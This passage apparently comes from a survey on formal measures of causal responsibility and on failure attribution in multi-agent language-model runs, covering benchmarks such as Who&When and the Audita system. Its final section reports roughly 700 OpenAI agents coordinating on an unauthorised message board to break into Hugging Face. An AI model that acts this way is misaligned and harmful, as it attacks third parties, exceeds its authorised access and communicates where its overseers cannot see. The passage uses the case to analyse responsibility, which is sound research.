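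Mu and Najib mainly want agents to consider their degrees of responsibility before they act. They combine each agent's expected reward with its degree of responsibility and compute strategies where no agent would gain by changing only its own. A self-driving car could then weigh a shorter journey against its share of responsibility for a possible crash.

### Taking away another agent's options

Vehicles and robots often affect each other without any collision, by leaving each other less room. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* measures this effect with a score called FeAR. All agents choose an acceleration at the same moment and keep it for a short time. An agent's feasible actions are the accelerations that would not lead it into a collision. The score of agent i towards agent j is

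(V_norm − V_actual) / V_norm

V_actual is the size of j's set of feasible actions given what everyone did. V_norm is its size if i alone had instead done what people normally expect, such as keeping the same speed and direction. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the result is limited to values between −1 and 1. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30 per cent of her feasible actions scores 0.3. If the pedestrian slows down, she gives the robot more room and scores −0.1.

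A vehicle can score lower by speeding up than by slowing down, even though speeding up seems more aggressive. In one crossing, a vehicle that accelerates scores −0.2 because it clears the path, while one that slows down scores 0.1 because it stays in the other vehicle's way.

The metric fails when two agents close in on a third. Agent 2 is standing still, and agents 1 and 3 accelerate towards it from opposite sides until it has no feasible action left. If agent 1 had stayed where it was, agent 2 still could not have avoided being hit by agent 3, and the same is true with agents 1 and 3 swapped. Agents 1 and 3 therefore both score 0. The paper acknowledges this as overdetermination and says it calls for a measure of group responsibility.

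The same formula can simply be applied to both attackers together. Replacing both their moves with the expected ones gives agent 2 some feasible actions again, so the pair scores almost exactly 1. Individual scores are also flawed in less extreme cases, because any option that two agents both block counts towards neither agent's score. They therefore understate how much a crowd has restricted someone's options.

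### Causing and being able to prevent

Karimian defines responsibility for groups, and separates having caused an outcome from having been able to prevent it. Strategic responsibility is based on the ability to prevent an outcome, and has two kinds. A group is actively responsible if its strategy forces the outcome whatever everyone else does, no smaller group could force it, and the outcome could have been avoided if the group and the others had all acted differently. A group is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else kept to their strategies. An agent can check for passive responsibility before acting, or a judge can assign it afterwards.

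In the thesis's example of the two half doses of poison, a guard could have stepped in before the waiter served the drink, and one of the killers planned to serve it if the waiter did not.

| Group | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Both ("combined") |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| the waiter | yes | no | no |
| the guard | no | yes | no |

The waiter's act was a cause, but refusing to serve would not have prevented the attempted murder. The guard did not cause it but could have stopped it. The killers are not actively responsible as a pair, because the guard's intervention would have defeated their plan. Karimian regards the combined notion as a richer form of attribution because it requires both contributing to the result and being able to prevent it.

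Applied to the two factories starting together, it gives a result that few people would accept.

| Group | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| speaker factory | yes | no | no |
| medicine factory | yes | no | no |
| both factories | no | yes | no |

Neither factory alone could have prevented the loss. The two together could have, but no single causal chain contains both starts, so no group has combined responsibility. Two killers who each pour half a lethal dose have combined responsibility, individually and as a pair, while two who each pour a full dose have none. One repair would be to count a group as causally responsible if every member belongs to some chain, even if the chains differ.

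Passive responsibility has the opposite weakness of applying too broadly. If a group could have prevented an outcome, so could any larger group that includes it, which means the definition applies to the guard together with any passer-by. Karimian notes that one can look for the smallest such groups instead.

### How people divide responsibility

Psychologists have tested some of these measures against ordinary judgments. In *Spreading the Blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had each participant play a game with three computer players, in which everyone counted the triangles in a complicated diagram. Three sets of participants each had a different rule for combining the four answers into a group result. After each round, participants assigned responsibility to every player. These judgments changed with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted them better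 than the rival models did.

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding Fault*, ran three experiments on teams in which some members needed each other to succeed and others could stand in for each other. A player who failed received more blame for the team's loss when a teammate who needed that player had succeeded than when a possible stand-in had succeeded. Across the experiments, blame depended on how many ways the player could have become decisive. The degree of responsibility does not capture this because it counts only the way that requires the fewest changes.

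To account for overdetermined outcomes, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, added a second factor to how close an agent came to being decisive. People also consider how important the agent seemed for the outcome before anyone acted. An experiment that varied both factors supported the model. The model can distinguish two half doses from two full ones before either is given, because the plan requires both half doses but only one full dose.

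Votes that pass with more support than they need offer a direct test of how people assign responsibility. In *Predicting Responsibility Judgments from Dispositional Inferences and Causal Attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) described political committees voting on a policy. Some participants judged how important and how surprising a member's vote was, and their answers predicted how responsible other participants held that member for the result. The formal measures treat all seven yes-voters equally, but people apparently hold a member more responsible for an unexpected vote because they infer something about the member's character from it.

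Richens and colleagues cite a similar finding that people more readily attribute harm to an agent who causes it directly than to one who causes it as a side effect. A program trained to reproduce such judgments would mix causation with character and intention, which Wright wanted to keep separate from causation.

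## Omissions, chance, continuous time and incomplete knowledge

In most of the examples so far, the candidate causes were acts with fixed effects, and the judge had a complete record. In practice, agents also fail to act, their acts can have uncertain or gradual effects, and a judge may know only part of what happened. Several formal accounts deal with one of these complications, but most exclude simultaneous actions to do so.

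### Guards who do nothing

Suppose polluted water will reach a gate between the lake and the river at step 3. One guard could close the gate at step 1 and another at step 2, but neither does, and the village loses its water. In the situation calculus, only actions in the history can be causes, so neither guard counts as a cause of the loss. The same holds in the game structures of Karimian and colleagues, where a guard who does nothing plays "wait", which never counts as part of a cause.

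Berreby and colleagues treat an omission as an event that occurs when an agent could have performed a particular action but did not. An omission doesn't change the world, but when tracing causes they give it the opposite effects of the action. Closing the gate would make "the gate is closed" true, so omitting to close it makes that fluent false. The open gate lets the polluted water through, and both omissions are causes of the water plant's failure.

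However, this model does not distinguish guards from bystanders. If the modeller lists a passer-by as able to close the gate, the passer-by's omission is a cause too. The modeller has to account for the guards' duty to close it in some other way, for example through the default actions that Richens and colleagues assign to each agent.

### Preventing an event

Making a fluent false is different from preventing an event. When someone closes the gate, "the gate is open" becomes false, and the trace records both the act and the change. Sarmiento and colleagues' NESS definition covers this case because a sufficient set of facts may include negated fluents. But if closing the gate saves the water plant, the trace contains no event for the prevented failure, so a program has to infer from general causal laws that the plant would have failed.

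Under Berreby and colleagues' definition, one event prevents another if three conditions hold:

- The first event makes false a precondition of the second, or of an automatic event that would have caused the second.
- All the other preconditions hold.
- The second event does not occur.

("Automatic" is their word for exogenous events. An event that takes away an agent's opportunity to act "excludes" the action instead of preventing it.)

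The second condition keeps a program from reporting that a driver prevented a collision by braking on an empty road. But it also makes the definition fail on duplication, as the but-for test does. Suppose a waste pipe has two automatic valves that close in the same step, and either would have stopped the discharge. The discharge requires both valves to be open. When each valve closes, the other is no longer open, so under the definition neither prevented the discharge. If one valve closes a step earlier, it alone counts as preventing it. The definition therefore handles preemption among preventers but not duplication. Berreby and colleagues left both kinds of case to future work.

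### Four tests on two guards

We cannot test an omission by deleting it and leaving everything else unchanged, because removing a guard's failure to close the gate means having the guard close it. Sarmiento and colleagues' four-run test for overdetermination excludes such cases, along with that of a driver who must turn either left or right. Berreby and colleagues instead replace an omission with the corresponding action, and an action with its omission.

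They do not apply this comparison to automatic events, because they are interested in agents' choices. Automatic events would also be hard to leave out. If there is speaker waste, the discharge occurs, so removing the discharge means changing something earlier or breaking the rules of the model.

Their four questions about an outcome then become exact tests, which compare a choice made at step *t* with other scenarios in which agents performed the same actions before *t*:

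- **Counterfactual validity:** The outcome disappears if one reverses the choice and keeps everyone's other actions, as far as they are still possible.
- **Cruciality:** The outcome occurs in no scenario in which the choice is reversed.
- **Extrinsic necessity:** The outcome occurs in every scenario in which the choice is reversed.
- **Elicited necessity:** The outcome occurs in every scenario that keeps the choice.

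We can see how the tests treat overdetermination by comparing the story of the shared gate with one in which the lake has two outlets. Each guard now has a separate gate, and polluted water through either one is enough to make the water plant fail. As before, the first guard can act only at step 1 and the second only at step 2.

| Test of the omission | Shared gate: first guard | Shared gate: second guard | Two gates: first guard | Two gates: second guard |
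|---|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactually valid | yes | yes | no | no |
| crucial | yes | yes | no | no |
| failure extrinsically necessary | no | no | no | yes |
| omission makes failure necessary | no | yes | yes | yes |

When two guards share a gate, either could prevent the harm, so each omission passes the but-for test. The harm requires both omissions, just as two half doses of poison are both needed to kill. The harm is overdetermined when there are two gates and both guards must act to prevent it.

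Berreby and colleagues say that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility, while elicited necessity tends to increase it. With two gates, the second guard therefore has an excuse that the first lacks, because the plant was going to fail whatever the second guard did. This seems too generous to the second guard, since the polluted water came through both gates at the same time.

If both guards have their only chance to act in the same step, neither has the excuse, because the other could still have acted too. This result is better, but the program cannot compute it. The program assumes that agents make only one choice per step, and it names each alternative scenario by the step at which a choice changes. Under the printed rules, two omissions in the same step therefore share one alternative scenario, in which both guards act. Each omission then appears to have made the difference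 by itself, even when there are two gates.

Extrinsic necessity is also narrower than the paper's examples suggest. In one example, somebody keeps money found on the floor and says that someone else would have taken it otherwise. The paper presents this as extrinsic necessity, but the formal definition requires that no choice by anyone could have avoided the outcome, and the other person could have left the money alone.

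### Acts with uncertain effects

*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) extends the situation calculus to actions whose results the agent does not control. The agent chooses an action, and the environment determines the reaction to it. In the paper's example, a robot that moves to a risky location may or may not become vulnerable.

If the history records the reactions, the usual definition for sequences of single actions still applies. If it records only the agent's actions, two weaker definitions apply instead. An action *certainly* causes an outcome if it is a cause under every combination of reactions, and *possibly* causes it if it is a cause under at least one.

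In the village story, suppose the speaker factory starts first, and currents may carry a factory's waste away before it pollutes the lake. The outcome is that the lake's pollution ends up above the threshold.

| What the currents can do | Is the pollution certain? | Speaker factory's start | Medicine factory's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither factory's waste can drift away | yes | certainly a cause | not a cause |
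| only speaker waste can drift away | yes | possibly a cause | possibly a cause |
| either factory's waste can drift away | no | possibly a cause | possibly a cause |

In the second row, the lake is certain to be polluted, but neither factory's start is certain to be a cause. If the speaker waste stays in the lake, it preempts the medicine waste. Otherwise, the medicine waste pollutes the lake. A rule that forbids only acts that are certain to cause harm would allow both factories to start. A rule that forbids any act that might cause harm would stop both, but it would also forbid acts with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, because this account has no probabilities.

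It also does not allow simultaneous actions, so if the two factories start together, the modeller must still list one first. If neither kind of waste can drift away, the factory listed first is certainly a cause and the other is not even possibly one, because "possibly" allows for different reactions by the environment but keeps the order of the actions fixed. Mu and Najib's strategy-based shares of responsibility allow both simultaneous moves and probabilities.

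Beckers (2025) adds chance to structural equations by letting an equation allow several values for the same inputs. When we change a possible cause, any variable whose inputs stay the same keeps its actual value. Suppose both factories start together and, by chance, only the medicine waste drifts away. If we remove the speaker factory, the medicine waste still drifts away, because nothing it depends on has changed. The lake stays below the threshold, so the speaker factory passes the but-for test. The model does not need to order the two starts. But if both kinds of waste stay in the lake, removing either factory alone makes no difference, which is the usual problem of duplication.

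### Quantities that change between actions

In the village model, the lake crosses the threshold in a single step, but real pollution builds up over time. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* defines causes for quantities that keep changing between actions. A hybrid model combines sudden changes, such as a pipe bursting, with continuous ones, such as a rising temperature.

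The modeller divides the possible conditions into contexts, only one of which can hold at a time, and gives each a formula for how a quantity changes. To identify the primary cause of the quantity reaching a given level, one first finds the interval between actions in which it reached that level and then stayed there. The primary cause is the action that brought about the context that held during that interval.

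The paper's example is a nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. The temperature rises by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has burst, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have. The pipe bursts at second 5 and the cooling fails at second 15. Someone measures the radiation at second 20, and someone repairs the pipe at second 26, after the core has passed 1,000 degrees.

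| Second | Event | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | pipe bursts | −50 |
| 15 | cooling fails | 300 |
| 20 | radiation measured | 800 |
| 26 | pipe repaired | 1,400 |

The core passed 1,000 degrees at second 22, while both faults were present. The cooling failure created that combination, so it is the primary cause. The definition correctly excludes the measurement, although it was the last action before the core reached that temperature. The definition also does not count the burst pipe as a primary cause, even though the pipe contributed to the heating. The paper leaves indirect causes to future work.

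Khan, Mehmood and Zilles support their definition with a modified but-for test. The test replaces the primary cause with an action that does nothing, then does the same to any action that becomes the primary cause in its place, until none is left. They prove that the outcome then no longer occurs or the history becomes impossible, provided that none of the relevant contexts held at the start. In the example, replacing the cooling failure is enough, because the burst pipe alone would have heated the core to only 685 degrees by second 26. They admit that the theorem does not prove their definition correct. A definition under which the last action in the history is always the primary cause would pass the same test.

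A lake that slowly fills with waste from two factories shows what can go wrong. Suppose the threshold is 100 kilograms of waste and each factory discharges 10 kilograms an hour. The speaker factory starts at hour 0, the medicine factory starts at hour 4, and an inspector takes a sample at hour 24. The lake reaches the threshold at hour 7, when it contains 70 kilograms of speaker waste and 30 kilograms of medicine waste. Either factory alone would have brought the lake to the threshold before the inspector took the sample.

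If the modeller uses a separate context for each combination of running factories, as in the reactor example, the primary cause is the medicine factory's start. The modified test gives the same result, but only by treating the speaker factory as a preempted cause even though it had already supplied most of the waste. The authors note that in hybrid domains a preempted cause can come before the actual cause.

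The verdict changes if the modeller uses one context, "at least one factory is running", and multiplies the rate by the number of factories, which the formalism seems to allow. Both models predict the same level of pollution at every moment, but in the second model the speaker factory's start brought about the context, so the speaker factory is the primary cause.

Two actions can happen at the same time in this framework, but the history still lists one before the other. If both factories start at hour 0, the model with separate contexts makes the factory listed second the primary cause, while the model with a single context makes it the factory listed first. The two factories can't both be primary causes in either model, because Khan, Mehmood and Zilles prove that an outcome has at most one primary cause.

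### Knowing some of the causes

So far, the verdicts have depended only on what happened. Khan and Lespérance also model what an agent knows about the causes, using the set of histories it considers possible. The agent knows that an action was a cause if the action was a cause in all of them.

In their example, a robot drops block 1, quenches both blocks, picks up block 1 and drops it again. The robot knows that block 1 is now broken, but not whether it was fragile at the start. If it was, the first drop broke it and is the only cause. If it was not, every action except quenching block 2 is a cause. The robot therefore knows that the first drop was a cause and that quenching block 2 was not, but is unsure about the other three actions.

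The robot can learn the rest by checking something else. If it knows that only glass blocks were fragile at the start, it can test whether block 1 is glass. More generally, an agent can learn all the causes from an observation if every history that fits the result has the same causes.

Gaining knowledge can be a cause. In another of their examples, a thief watches a bank customer enter a PIN, steals the card and withdraws $500. Watching the customer enter the PIN changed only what the thief knew, but he could not have withdrawn the money without doing so, so it is one of the causes of his having $500.

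Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv combine this account with chance in *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025). Their robot sends a message, then moves through three locations in a row. It knows that either the first or the second location is risky, but not which, and it cannot see whether a move made it vulnerable. Afterwards, it knows that if it is vulnerable, the first move was a cause, because that move either took it to the risky location or put it in a position to go there next. It does not know whether the second move was a cause.

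Once the robot checks and finds that it is vulnerable, it knows that the first move was a cause. If it then finds that the second location is the risky one, it knows that the second move was a cause too. An agent can also lose knowledge by acting, unlike in Khan and Lespérance's earlier account. For example, the robot knows at the start that it is not vulnerable, but no longer knows this after it moves.

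### When the order is unknown

Suppose an investigating agent knows that both factories polluted the lake but not which discharge came first. Khan and Lespérance assume that agents observe every action, and only cite existing work on relaxing this assumption. One can still apply their idea of knowledge by listing the possible histories. The table uses the NESS verdicts of Sarmiento and colleagues, whose account allows events to start simultaneously.

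| Claim | Speaker waste first | Medicine waste first | Both together | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one factory caused the loss of water | true | true | true | it is true |
| the speaker factory was a cause | true | false | true | undecided |
| the medicine factory was a cause | false | true | true | undecided |
| stopping one factory alone would have saved the water | false | false | false | it is false |

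The agent can therefore conclude that one or both factories caused the loss, but it can't tell whether a particular one did. It also knows that the village would have kept its water only if neither factory had polluted the lake, and knowing this is enough to prevent another loss.

Khan and Lespérance's own definition of causes would make the agent overconfident. It allows only one action at a time, so the third history, in which the factories discharge together, has to be represented as one of the first two. The agent would then be certain that exactly one factory was a cause, and would be wrong if the third history was the actual one.

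The unknown order also creates a smaller technical problem. Khan and Lespérance identify a cause by an action and its position in the history, so that they can refer to the same act across possible histories. If the order is unknown, the speaker factory's start can have a different position in each history, so the agent must ask whether the start was a cause at some position rather than at a particular one.

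Further evidence helps only if it distinguishes between the histories. A sample showing that both kinds of waste are now in the lake fits all three. An earlier sample, taken when the lake was already above the threshold but contained only speaker waste, would show that the speaker factory was the only cause. Evidence that the discharges happened at different times would show that only one factory was the cause, but not which one.

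If the agent must act before finding such evidence, it can assign probabilities to the histories. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv describe an account by Chockler and others that uses structural equations to do this for legal cases. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the speaker waste coming first, 0.3 to the medicine waste coming first and 0.2 to both coming together. The speaker factory was then a cause with probability 0.7 and the medicine factory with probability 0.5. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because both factories may have been causes, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the damages.

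## Finding the cause of failure in runs of language-model agents

Developers often build systems in which several language-model agents pass messages and tool results to one another. When such a system fails, its log may contain a hundred steps and several mistakes. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". Most methods for it use a but-for test and assume that one agent acts at a time, so they have trouble with overdetermination and simultaneous events.

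### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t, and let τ′ be the run that results from replacing that mistake with a correct action. The mistake is a decisive error if it passes a but-for test, meaning that Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes pass, the earliest counts as the cause.

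Suppose a user asks for the combined price of two spare parts. Agent A looks up one price at step 3, agent B looks up the other at step 6, and a third agent adds them. Both A and B copy a wrong price, and the two errors don't cancel out.

| Run | First price | Second price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| what happened | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| only step 3 corrected | right | wrong | wrong |
| only step 6 corrected | wrong | right | wrong |
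| both corrected | right | right | right |

Either error alone was enough to make the total wrong, so correcting only one doesn't make the run succeed, and neither error is decisive. Sarmiento and colleagues use the same four runs to detect overdetermination.

This result depends on what Zhang and colleagues mean when they say that the actions after step t are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If those actions include B's lookup at step 6, correcting A's error at step 3 also corrects B's, and A's error becomes decisive. B's error is still not decisive, because correcting it leaves step 3 wrong. But on this reading the earliest mistake in a run is always the cause, however trivial. If an agent had misspelled the user's name at step 1, the misspelling would be the cause, because correcting it would also correct both lookups.

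*Who Broke the System?* (2026) has a clearer version, in which the agents continue from the corrected step under their usual policies. In this version, a failed run has a decisive step only if a single correction would have prevented the failure, so some failed runs may have none.

A run can also have several decisive errors, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes to error propagation. Correcting any one of them would have prevented the failure, unlike in overdetermination, where correcting a single error is not enough. Choosing only the earliest decisive error therefore leaves out other but-for causes. If two agents worked in parallel, the choice may depend only on which agent's error the log lists first.

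### The dataset and the scores

Zhang and colleagues also released Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled the systems behind 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts read the logs and labelled one agent and one step in each. Under the guidelines, they had to choose the most serious mistake if several agents had made mistakes, and they had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The spare-parts run would therefore get a label, but it would be based on a judgment of severity rather than on the definition.

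Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the labelled errors. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, with 53.5 per cent accuracy, and reading it step by step worked best for identifying the step, with 14.2 per cent. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of system. Random guessing would identify about 21 per cent of the agents and 12 per cent of the steps.

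Scores have since risen. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares the best published results with rules that always select the same position in a run.

| Who&When runs | Best step accuracy in the original paper | Best published since | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithm-assembled systems | 25.5% | 52% | 16% (first step) |
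| hand-built system | 8.8% | 28% | 12% (last step) |

The newer systems clearly do more than guess a position, but their scores still measure agreement with the experts' labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 released failures and found that the fault often began before the step that human annotators labeled decisive.

### Allowing several answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tanjim et al., 2026) allows several labels per failure instead of one. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the marked steps, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one expert.

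The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model's ranking from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest among single models, with 0.44 on runs of the hand-built system and 0.79 on the others. A random ranking scores 0.13 and 0.31, respectively.

In the spare-parts run, an expert could mark both lookups, which is an improvement, but the marks would look the same if correcting either lookup had been enough to save the run. In and colleagues also explain multiple answers as different views of what the agents should have done, but both wrong prices are faults on any view. Their model still allows only one agent to act at each step.

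Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a collection of runs with every error marked, 81.1 per cent of 143 runs contain more than one error. That doesn't make the failures overdetermined, since many of the errors may have been harmless. *MarkovSim* (2026), which tests an agent that runs computer simulations, describes a run in which the agent repaired one fault but still failed because of a second fault it had not detected. If the first fault would also have ruined the run, the failure would have been overdetermined without the repair.

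### Rerunning the agents

Reading a log cannot show what would have happened if an error had been corrected. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes several methods for defining causes by a counterfactual but never running it. The method in *Who Broke the System?* is one of them, since it uses a language model to estimate the result from the log.

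Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, does run the counterfactual. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which the labelled error passes the but-for test by construction. This procedure excludes runs with two independently fatal errors, so a method can get a perfect score without being tested on one. Some of the labels are also easy to guess. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one text-game agent, choosing the last step that contains any reasoning finds the inserted error 99.7 per cent of the time.

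Naagarajan and Streif instead replayed failures that occurred naturally on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent) had such a change. Most of the others lacked one because the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, which is a failure by omission rather than overdetermination. If an agent makes two irreversible errors, however, only the first meets this definition.

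Other methods correct a step and let the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) searches for single steps whose replacement turns failure into success. *ReplayRCA* (2026) counts a diagnosis as right if the agent succeeds after the correction, and adds a placebo rerun so that a lucky second attempt doesn't count as support for the diagnosis. In the spare-parts run, a diagnosis that names A's lookup as the cause would count as wrong unless B happened to find the right price the second time.

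*MAGMA-GEN* (2026) avoids this problem by applying several diagnoses to the same run, one after another, because fixing the first visible error may only expose the next. This is probably enough for someone who just wants a working system, but it does not show whether each error was sufficient to cause the failure or whether the errors were harmful only together.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the same model redo the decision at one step, lets the run continue from there, and repeats this many times. A step's effect is the resulting fall in the failure rate. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so Shah takes the cause to be the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero. A second method uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for the failure among the steps.

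Shah tested the Shapley method on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The steps received scores of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455. That value implies that each step goes wrong again in 30 per cent of reruns. One can use the same rate to calculate the exact results for a run in which either error alone is enough to cause failure, a case Shah does not test.

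| Case | Effect of redoing the first step | Effect of redoing the second step | Step named as the cause | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both errors needed | 0.91 | 0.70 | second | 0.455 each |
| either error enough | 0.49 | 0 | first | 0.245 each |

The latest-step rule assigns blame to one error in each case, and in the second case it assigns none to an agent whose error was sufficient for the failure. The two errors have equal Shapley values.

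### A system that uses a definition of actual cause

Most of these methods use some form of the but-for test. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) instead applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to systems in which agents can work in parallel. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The program discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which deals with preemption. It then searches for the smallest causes among the remaining commands and reruns the system to confirm them.

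A message that belongs to a cause gets the score 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is the set of messages in the cause and W is the set held fixed. This score is a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. An agent's score is the highest score among its messages. Two agents whose commands were each sufficient get 1/2 each, as the two factories did.

Du and Chen tested the system on live runs, in which three solvers worked on school mathematics problems in parallel and another agent, the aggregator, combined their answers. They also tested it on simulated robot accidents, including some in which either of two commands would have caused the accident on its own. The error in the table is the total distance between the reported responsibility scores and the correct ones.

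| Method | Live runs | Two sufficient commands |
|---|---|---|
| language model reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.500 |
| one step at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.833 |
| Audita, causes only | 0.408 | 0.667 |
| Audita, causes and duties | 0.170 | 0.000 |

Without its rules about duties, Audita did no better on the live runs than testing one step at a time, so the formal definition does not explain its advantage there. The correct scores assign no responsibility to an agent that broke no duty, so a method that reports only causes loses marks for naming agents that were involved but blameless. When Du and Chen changed the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Audita reports breach and causation separately, as Wright would want, but this benchmark grades them together.

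In most failures in the live runs, a single label would leave out one of the causes. A solver's error and the aggregator's failure to do its duty were joint causes in 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 failures in the three sets of runs. Both were necessary for the failure, so these cases are not overdetermined. (Du and Chen give the range as 95 to 98 per cent, but 43 of 47 is 91 per cent.)

The evidence for Audita comes from simulations, and its method requires a system that can be rerun. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, while the three language-model prompting methods that Du and Chen compared it with scored 41.3, 41.8 and 51.1 per cent. The exact search also takes twice as long with each additional candidate, and can handle about eight candidates in one second.

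### Seven hundred agents at once

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings and reports that there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR figures reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

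These figures don't show whether any one agent was necessary. Because so many participants shared what they learned, others could perhaps have done the work of any agent that dropped out. Suppose, for illustration, that any ten of the 700 would have been enough. Then no agent passes the but-for test, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/691 under Chockler and Halpern's definition.

Reruns would not easily settle the question either. Testing every agent and every pair, as in the four-run test, would take 245,351 runs, and in the illustration no pair would pass because removing it would still leave 698 agents. Audita's exact search is not feasible with 700 candidates. The reruns would also need a safe copy of the systems involved, and Shah notes that models served by outside providers do not repeat their behaviour exactly.

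Investigators could more easily test something the agents shared, such as the message board. Rerunning the agents many times without it would show how much the attack depended on their ability to coordinate, even if investigators never learned which of the 700 agents were necessary.
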